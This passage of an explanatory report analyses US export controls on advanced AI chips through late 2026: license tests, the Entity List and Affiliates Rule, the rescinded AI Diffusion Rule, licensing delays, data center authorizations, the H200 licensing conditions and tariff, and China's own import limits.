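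In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. This made it unclear whether a seller needed a license to ship .a chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. In June 2026, the relevant paragraph of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's online edition of the regulation, still required a license for .a chips to "any destination worldwide" and did not mention headquarters. If BIS was ignoring that paragraph for Malaysia, a literal reader could conclude that the subsidiary's order needed no license. That result would have been absurd, because the subsidiary would have needed a license for the slower chips but not for the faster ones.

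BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS had promised not to enforce what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the headquarters test was older than that rule, so the promise did not cover it.

Sources disagree about how much damage the uncertainty did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) attributes the guidance to confusion in the industry. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. It also raises the possibility that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months. That figure looks too high, because the guidance came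 only about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement and less than seventeen months after the AI Diffusion Rule was published.

BIS has the stronger legal argument. The printed regulation required a license throughout, so no seller could point to a text that allowed the sale. At most, a seller could say it had understood BIS not to be enforcing the requirement. That understanding matters more for penalties than for legality, and BIS appears to have taken it into account. The guidance reminds companies how to report their own violations, but it also lets "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR keep using and servicing the chips they have, "until further notice". A company that bought chips in good faith in 2025 can therefore keep its data center running, but it has no assurance of how long.

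### Buyers on a list

Some buyers need a license because BIS has named them on a list, most importantly the Entity List. An entry on the Entity List often covers every item subject to the EAR, so a listed company may need a license for a gaming card or an office laptop as well as for an accelerator. The entry applies wherever the company receives the goods. A seller still has to check these lists even when a buyer in Japan or India passes the location and headquarters tests.

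The list's traditional weakness is that a subsidiary is a separate legal person. If BIS lists a manufacturer in Shanghai, the manufacturer can set up a new company under a different name, and the new company is not on the list. BIS can add it later, but setting up a company takes days and listing one usually takes much longer.

BIS tried to remove this weakness on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect immediately. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that they own by 50% or more, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists* (2025) describes. The stakes of several listed owners are added together. If one listed company owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor is covered because their combined stake is 55%. The Treasury Department has long used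 a similar rule for financial sanctions.

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before the White House suspended it. The White House announced the suspension on November 1, 2025, after trade talks with China, and it began on November 10. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) noted in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically after a year unless BIS acted again, and advised companies to use the time to find out who owned their customers.

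BIS extended the suspension four days before the deadline. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the 50% rule is therefore not in force, and a subsidiary of a listed company is restricted only if BIS has listed it too or some other control applies. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. A two-month extension after a twelve-month suspension suggests that Washington wants to keep the rule available for use in negotiations. It also leaves companies unable to plan, because a distributor that signs a contract in December for delivery in February does not know whether its customer will be a restricted party by then.

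For most subsidiaries that the Affiliates Rule would cover, its suspension does not change whether AI chips require a license, because their parents are Chinese and the headquarters test already requires one. The rule would add to that test in two kinds of cases. The first is a joint venture owned equally by a listed Chinese company and a Thai company, where it may be unclear which is the ultimate parent, but the listed company's share meets the rule's 50% threshold. The second is a subsidiary of a listed company headquartered in a country outside D:5, such as Turkey or Singapore, because the headquarters test does not cover that subsidiary.

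Separate rules cover military end users in China and a few other countries. These users include armed forces, national police, government intelligence organizations, and companies whose activities support military uses. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but it is not complete, so a seller who knows that an unlisted Chinese company builds missile guidance systems cannot rely on the company's absence from the list. Since every advanced accelerator already needs a license for China, these rules make the most difference for ordinary electronics and chips below the 3A090 limits, which a Chinese civilian buyer could often receive without a license. The Affiliates Rule would also have extended the Military End-User List to subsidiaries, but that part is suspended too.

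### The rejected alternative

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released in its last week in office, would have replaced most of the current rules with a single worldwide system. Under the current rules, a buyer needs a license only if its location, parent company or name triggers a requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license by default for every export of a 3A090.a chip, with the country determining how easy it was to obtain a license or avoid needing one. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025) mentions news reports that Biden officials had consulted the incoming Trump team about the rule.

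Commentators described the system as three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, would have had almost unrestricted access.
- Companies from the arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have faced near-certain refusal.
- All other countries, some 150 of them, would have had a national cap on the computing power they could import under ordinary licenses.

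The cap was 790,000,000 TPP for each country for the years 2025 to 2027. Until a country reached it, BIS would presume that applications should be approved, and after that it would refuse them. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the cap equaled 50,000 H100s. A country whose government gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. Large cloud companies that met BIS's security conditions could build under a separate allowance.

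Because BIS set the cap in TPP, the number of chips it allowed would have fallen with each generation. The cap was enough for about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200s, 14,600 B300s or 5,600 Rubin chips. Some of that decline is reasonable, since newer chips do more work. But a country that bought B300s instead of B200s to train models at 8 bits would have used 50% more of its cap per chip and gained no speed.

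The strongest argument for the caps was that limiting the total number of chips in a country also limits how many can be diverted from it, so BIS would not have needed to guess which country smugglers would use next. The caps would also have kept most of the world's large AI data centers in the United States and a few allied countries, and given governments in the middle tier a reason to agree to American security standards.

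The objections came from the industry and from foreign governments. The tiers divided the European Union, whose market is supposed to have no internal barriers. Seventeen of its 27 members, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle tier, while Germany and France were in the top one. India and Israel were also in the middle tier, although BIS places both in its favored country groups. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese manufacturers were struggling to supply their own market, so it is uncertain how many customers would have switched, but a government planning for the next decade might well have wanted a second supplier.

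Critics also called the rule disproportionate, because it would have brought a Chilean university or a Polish hospital group into a licensing system meant to keep chips from China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing both this complaint and the diplomatic one.

The earlier rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026, when a new rule deleted its caps and most of its license exceptions. The new rule also removed a separate control on exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

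The administration has since moved partway back toward its predecessor's view. By adding Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, it accepted that controls on China and Chinese subsidiaries were not enough, and that countries friendly to the United States could need licenses too. But it lists the countries it distrusts, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule listed trusted ones. This is much better for India and Poland but less clearly so for Malaysia, because the old system at least published the amount that BIS would normally approve.

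### Five buyers

Suppose that each of five companies orders 2,000 Nvidia B300s in December 2026.

**A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore** needs a license under both the location test and the headquarters test. Before November 19, the location test did not apply to Singapore, but the subsidiary already needed a license because of its Chinese parent, so the addition of Singapore changes little for this buyer. It would still need a license under the headquarters test if it moved the project to Japan. If the Chinese parent sold the subsidiary to a Singaporean group, the headquarters test would no longer apply, but the location test still would.

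A Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian owners passes the headquarters test but fails the location test, so at home it now needs a license for chips it could have bought without one a month earlier. It could still buy them without a license for a data center in Japan, because neither test restricts Malaysian companies outside the listed countries. If an American company bought it, it would not need a license in Malaysia either, since its ultimate parent would then be in the United States. The rule may encourage Malaysian operators to seek American owners, or at least to let an American company own the servers.

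**Microsoft in Malaysia** needs no license, as long as the seller files its reports. This is clear if Microsoft owns and runs the servers, but less clear if a Malaysian company buys them, installs them in its own building and rents all of them to Microsoft. The chips would then go to a Malaysian owner, and Microsoft would be a customer using them over a network. The seller would be wise to ask BIS before shipping rather than assume that having Microsoft as the tenant removes the need for a license.

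**An Indian company** building in India needs no license under either test, because India is in A:5 and in no D group. The seller still has to check the Entity List, which includes some Indian companies, and watch for signs that the chips will go elsewhere. If the same company builds in Malaysia, it needs a license, just as the Malaysian company does. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, its 2,000 chips, with a combined TPP of 108,000,000, would have used nearly 14% of India's cap.

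A Saudi company needs a license for AI chips it installs in Saudi Arabia because the country is in D:4. This has been true since November 2023, and the November 2026 rule did not change it. An American company building in Riyadh also needs a license. But if the Saudi company puts the chips in a data center in France, neither the location test nor the headquarters test requires a license, since France is in A:5 and Saudi Arabia is not in D:5.

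## How licenses are granted and on what conditions

The Malaysian company needs a license for its 2,000 B300s, but it does not have to apply for one itself. If the servers were leaving the United States, the American exporter or an authorized agent there would have to apply. For a reexport from Taiwan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part of the EAR, also lets foreign parties to the sale apply, directly or through an American agent. The Taiwanese manufacturer is more likely to apply, because it knows exactly which chips are in the servers and BIS can penalize it for shipping them without a license.

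The applicant files online and describes the items, their value and their intended use. It must give the name and address of every party to the transaction. If it is unsure whether someone counts as a party, it should name them anyway and explain their role. This rule does not cover shareholders, but an applicant that leaves out a Chinese ultimate parent is hiding the fact most likely to decide the case, because the parent affects both whether the sale needs a license and how BIS reviews the application.

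A company can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a sale needs a license and whether BIS would likely grant one. The opinion does not commit BIS to granting the license. BIS keeps applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS agrees to release them, so outsiders learn about most AI chip licenses from company announcements or leaks, and rarely learn about refusals.

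### Four departments and a 90-day limit

BIS shares the decision with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The EAR sets out these steps:

1. BIS has nine days to check the application and, unless it can act on it at once, refer it to the other departments.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. BIS treats silence as no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency body called the Operating Committee decides. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair.
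4. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.

BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the count pauses while BIS waits for answers from the applicant, has officials check the buyer abroad, or seeks assurances from the buyer's government. An application that passes the limit stays pending and is not approved by default.

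If BIS intends to refuse an application, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a reply. An approved license normally lasts four years and often carries conditions, such as a limit on who may use the chips or a requirement to report where they are.

### How long decisions take

BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Decisions took 38 days on average. By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days, and BIS was processing nearly 20% fewer applications, which suggests a little over 30,000. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) takes these later figures from BIS's annual reports to Congress.

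The averages cover everything BIS licenses, from machine tools to chemicals, and they count only finished cases. An application pending for 400 days does not affect the average until BIS decides it, so when the backlog is growing, the average can understate how long an applicant is likely to wait.

Companies report longer waits. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. In a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33% reported more than 300. But CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* rests on only 31 substantive responses and cannot separate sales to allies from sales to countries of concern. Companies with a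 stuck application are also more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence that very long delays happen than of how common they are.

Staff losses partly explain the delays. BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives a similar figure for the whole Commerce Department. It also cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 30% of companies thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

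Under the November 2026 rule, applications from five more countries go to the same office. Nvidia releases a new generation of data center chips roughly every year, so a buyer that waits nine months for a license may receive chips that its competitors are already replacing.

### What BIS presumes

BIS publishes a review policy for many kinds of sale, which sets the departments' starting assumption. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its sale should be an exception. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption, so the outcome depends more on the particular buyer and on current politics.

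The table compares current policies with those in the AI Diffusion Rule, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes them.

| Sale | Review policy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for companies based in, or with a parent in, an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Presumption of denial, with exceptions | In force |
| Some slower data center chips, such as the H200, for China and Macau | Case by case, with conditions | In force since January 2026 |
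| Chips for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Case by case | In force since November 2026 |
| Chips for the United States' 18 favored allies | Presumption of approval | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Chips for most other countries | Presumption of approval up to the national cap, then denial | Never enforced, now rescinded |

Under the policy on data centers, a Chinese company has a better chance, at least on paper, of renting B300s abroad than of buying them. If it wants to buy the chips, it faces a presumption of denial, but if a data center abroad wants to buy them and rent them to that company, BIS reviews the application case by case. This is odd, though BIS may want room to approve harmless commercial uses.

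The Malaysian company's position is less certain because BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule gives no presumption for Malaysia or the other four countries the rule added. The company should therefore prepare for a full review of its owners, customers and security.

### Approval for a data center

An operator that expects to buy chips repeatedly could seek approval for a data center instead of for each order. BIS created the data center validated end-user (VEU) program in October 2024 by extending an older program for companies in China and India. Once BIS lists an operator and its data center's address, sellers can ship there without individual licenses. Each shipment must match the items, name and address in the listing, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

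Approval is harder to get than an ordinary license in one respect. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, a committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy must approve an operator unanimously, whereas in ordinary licensing a department that objects can be overruled. The committee can remove an approved operator by a simple majority.

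The 2024 terms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, have the committee consider several things, including:

- whether the operator can prevent misuse of its computing power as well as theft of the chips
- its record of complying with US export controls and its plan for protecting controlled technology
- its relationships with American and foreign companies
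- its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials

The departments may also ask for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbids the operator to provide one (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the operator's own government may also have to give assurances. An operator that meets every technical standard can therefore still fail if its government will not cooperate.

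The Bureau of Industry and Security added more detailed security standards with the AI Diffusion Rule. Under its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an operator needed a credible plan or a proven record on physical, cyber and personnel security, and on respect for human rights. The cybersecurity standard drew on FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

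After approval, the operator must report to BIS twice a year. It has to list the controlled items it holds, when they arrived and who received them. It must also explain how it is using its computing power, name its current customers and describe what each uses that power for. The chips must stay in the operator's own approved facilities unless BIS permits a move.

The customer reports are probably the program's most useful safeguard. An ordinary license application describes the buyer to BIS before delivery, when a new data center may have no tenants, but the reports could reveal a Chinese customer that arrives a year later. The requirement is also demanding, because a Malaysian bank or ministry may not want its cloud provider to describe its computing to a foreign government every six months, and a competitor that buys each shipment under a separate license might not have to file such reports.

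Investors also cannot fully rely on the status, because BIS can suspend, revise or revoke it. The best-known members of the older program were the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year, after which they had to rely on licenses. A data center operator could lose its status in the same way after committing billions of dollars to a building.

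The AI Diffusion Rule would have split the data center program into national and universal authorizations. A national authorization would have covered one country, up to a limit on computing power. A universal authorization, open to companies from the United States and its 18 favored allies, would have covered most of the world. An American company with a universal authorization would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. A company from an allied country could have put no more than 25% of its capacity outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there.

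The November 2026 rescission should remove the two-part system and its geographic limits, but the original program probably remains in effect because it came from a separate rule. If BIS applies the 2024 terms, Malaysia became an eligible destination when the new license requirement took effect, because those terms cover any country outside Country Group D:5 to which AI chip exports require a license.

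BIS kept one permission from the AI Diffusion Rule that matters in Malaysia, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS wrote it in 2025 for private companies that develop, produce or store AI hardware for customers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A Malaysian factory that assembles servers may therefore be able to receive chips without a license, though it is not allowed to use them to train a model. A Malaysian data center still needs a license.

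### Agreements between governments

Governments can also negotiate access for their companies, but BIS still has to grant a license or change the EAR, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. A joint statement promising hundreds of thousands of chips is evidence of what the White House wants, but a seller that shipped chips based on the statement alone would violate the law.

Diplomacy can still speed up a review, because the president's aides can settle a disagreement that would otherwise move slowly through the committees. But it may be hard to tell what the other country gave in return. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received from the Emirates. A published review policy gives a smaller country less room to bargain, but it lets that country see what other buyers had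 to do.

President Trump established the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages. Each package combines chips and data center equipment with data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Groups of companies propose packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department selects among the proposals, and the government can then support the chosen ones with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or diplomatic help.

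The order requires each proposal under the program to comply with export controls, so a group that wins government support for a data center in Vietnam still needs a license for its AI chips. Hoodline's *D.C. Red Tape Chokes Trump's AI Chip Export Blitz* (2026) reports that the administration opened a call for proposals in April 2026, and relays industry complaints that BIS lacked the capacity to process the licenses. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was therefore soliciting sales that it might take most of a year to approve.

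### Investment as a condition

Licenses that BIS granted in 2025 for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia required buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS had to negotiate these terms individually, which added to the work of its remaining staff.

In March 2026, press reports described a draft rule that would have extended the idea to other countries. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the United States would have considered asking foreign governments for investment in American AI data centers or for security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. BIS's summary of its November rule contains no such condition, so the government can still demand investment in a particular negotiation, but it is not a general requirement of the EAR.

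Requiring chip buyers to invest in the United States does little to prevent diversion. A buyer that spends $5 billion on a data center in Texas can still resell its chips at home just as easily, although the investment gives Washington an asset to threaten. The condition also favors buyers with a lot of capital. A sovereign wealth fund may have planned to invest in the United States anyway and can count that money toward the requirement, but a Malaysian cloud company that has borrowed to buy 2,000 chips cannot also invest an equal amount in the United States.

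### First call for American buyers

Some members of Congress want American customers to have the first chance to buy scarce chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to do this. A company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify that American buyers had been able to order them first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms.

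Supporters argued that a chip sold to a Chinese company is one that an American start-up or university cannot buy. According to press reports, Amazon and Microsoft also backed the bill, which would have moved both up the queue for chips. Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. It said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition worldwide, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have.

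If Nvidia is right about supply, it could easily sign most of the certifications. But a promise about future backlogs is harder to make because customers order a year or more ahead, and an American competitor could delay a foreign sale by placing an order. The supporters have a good point about production capacity, since making an H200 can use memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into a newer chip, even if no American customer wants the H200.

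The Senate included the proposal in its version of the defense bill for fiscal 2026, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025. BIS adopted part of the idea the next month. Its conditions for selling some chips to China include protections for American customers' supply and for the foundry capacity that serves them (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions do not apply to the Malaysian company's order.

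Congress is considering export controls in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The bill draws on the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, such as the B300, to China for at least 18 months. Neither article lists the GAIN AI Act among the bill's sources. As of December 9, 2026, the defense bill was not law, and no statute gave American buyers priority for AI chips.

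## Sales to China and China's own limits on buyers

Congress has not yet banned AI chip sales to China, so BIS decides which American chips Chinese companies may buy. In January 2026 it became willing to license some older ones, chiefly Nvidia's H200, and by the end of May it had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese customers. Few of them appear to have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government has limited imports.

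### The January 2026 rule

BIS used to review applications to sell powerful data center chips to China under a presumption of denial. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed some of them case by case. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

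The table applies the two limits to several chips, based on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| AMD MI355X | 60,400 | about 8,000 | No |

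The MI325X is less than 1% below the total processing performance (TPP) limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, so it probably chose the limits to fit them. Entry 3A090 itself has no bandwidth limit for processors.

The rule applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, or for one that a Chinese company wants to install in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a license for chips it will use in China than for chips it will use abroad, although US officials could probably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

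The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for the seller's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. This condition does not cover memory manufacturing capacity.

BIS caps sales to China at 50% of American sales of the same product. It measures both in total processing performance (TPP), from the chip's first shipment to American customers to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold 1.2 million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 600,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, like the H800, could not qualify because it would have no American sales.

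BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap measures this poorly because it ignores the faster chips that American customers now buy. It will probably tighten as American customers stop ordering the H200, regardless of how the two countries' overall computing capabilities compare.

The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List will have remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include most of its customers.

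A cloud company must also promise not to transfer the weights of any model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba sells cloud services and has published many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the promise would stop it from publishing any Qwen model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS would notice a published model but would have trouble proving which chips Alibaba had used to train it.

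An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The tests guard against a seller shipping faster chips than it declared, but they cannot show how the buyer will use the chips. Because the testing must take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China, which gives the US government an opportunity to tax them.

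### The 25% payment

The Trump administration first asked for a share of chip sales to China in 2025. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and said three months later that it would license them, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25%, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

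The administration collects the 25% as an import tariff. The president imposed it in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the day after BIS released its rule. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers and certain other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will be reexported. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they reexport goods, but the accounting firm EY (2026) notes that they cannot reclaim this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, concludes in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the rule and the tariff together amount to a 25% export fee.

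Critics have three main legal objections:

- The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raised this as a possible problem with taking a share of licensed chip sales.
- The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application.
- The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It is hard to see what threat an H200 poses by spending a few days in an American laboratory.

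The government can defend the payment as a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. It can also cite a 1976 Supreme Court decision that Section 232 lets the president charge license fees to adjust imports, which the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China*. But that case concerned oil for use in the United States, whereas these chips enter the country only because BIS requires it.

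The government would have more trouble defending the payment as a charge for the security review. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A 25% tariff has the same flaw, since it comes to $7,500 on a $30,000 chip and testing the chip does not cost that much.

The export tax objection therefore seems serious, but a court may never rule on it. The companies that pay the tariff are best placed to sue, but they want the sales to continue. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks the payment was a condition for allowing the sales. If Nvidia won such a case, the administration could stop approving its licenses.

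### What China allows its companies to buy

China restricts purchases of American AI chips largely through instructions to companies and customs officials. Unlike the EAR, these instructions are not published, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources.

China's strictest known limit on buyers applies to data centers that receive state money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had told new state-funded projects to use only domestic AI chips, ruling out even the H20. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Most Chinese data centers have received some state support, so the limit could reach well beyond government agencies, but Reuters did not establish how much support would bring a project under the guidance.

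In July 2025, soon after the United States said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged private companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. The American ban caused the initial drop, but Chinese pressure helped prevent a recovery after the ban ended.

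The H200 is harder for Beijing to turn away than the H20. Tom's Hardware put it at roughly six times as powerful, and its TPP is 6.7 times as high. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the chip in. By July, according to The Information, officials were telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models, and the total might be under 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

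ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent took the first deliveries under this system in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong, the obvious place to put those chips, does not have the electricity to run them.

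A large private technology company can therefore still buy some H200s for training if both governments approve, but a data center covered by the state funding guidance cannot, even with a BIS license. Beijing's policy on less powerful chips is less clear. In September 2025 Beijing reportedly told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia workstation chip made for China. A year later ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a newer one, the RTX PRO 5500, so they probably did not expect Beijing to block it.

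### Licensed, shipped and accepted

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released detailed records of applications for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The records and later press reports give very different numbers for each stage of a sale:

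| Stage | Chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licensed | 879,868 | BIS approvals in the same period |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | H200s, early November 2026 |
| Delivered to large internet companies | about 10,000 each | H200s for "several" companies, in the months before November 2026 |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to ship. Applications for some of the rest may still have been pending rather than refused. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

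All four companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The committee stresses this in its announcement, but the list is separate from the BIS lists, and a company on it does not automatically count as a military end user under the EAR. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law's finding that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Possible haste in the reviews is more worrying, because case-by-case review protects security only if reviewers have time to look at each case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

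For months, the licenses led to few sales. Kessler told the committee in July that companies had shipped a "trivial" quantity of H200s and equivalent chips, as *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports. Shipments then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

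The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two anonymous sources in another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). It is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Reuters had earlier reported a price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 90,000 chips, and 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stock, or the estimate may be too high. The revenue figure is better evidence of completed sales, because Nvidia gave it to investors and could face legal action if it were false.

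Deliveries to the mainland were smaller still. If "several" companies means between three and six, and each received 10,000 chips, the total would be 30,000 to 60,000, or about 3% to 7% of the number BIS had licensed. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. American law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips in a warehouse there count as having reached China even if Beijing has not let them into the mainland.

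On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more chips with that much stock apparently waiting in Hong Kong.

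### How much computing power China has

China's own manufacturers, led by Huawei, supply much of the computing power that it cannot import. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,500, four-fifths of the H200's, and slower memory. The harder question is how many chips Huawei can make. Published estimates differ greatly:

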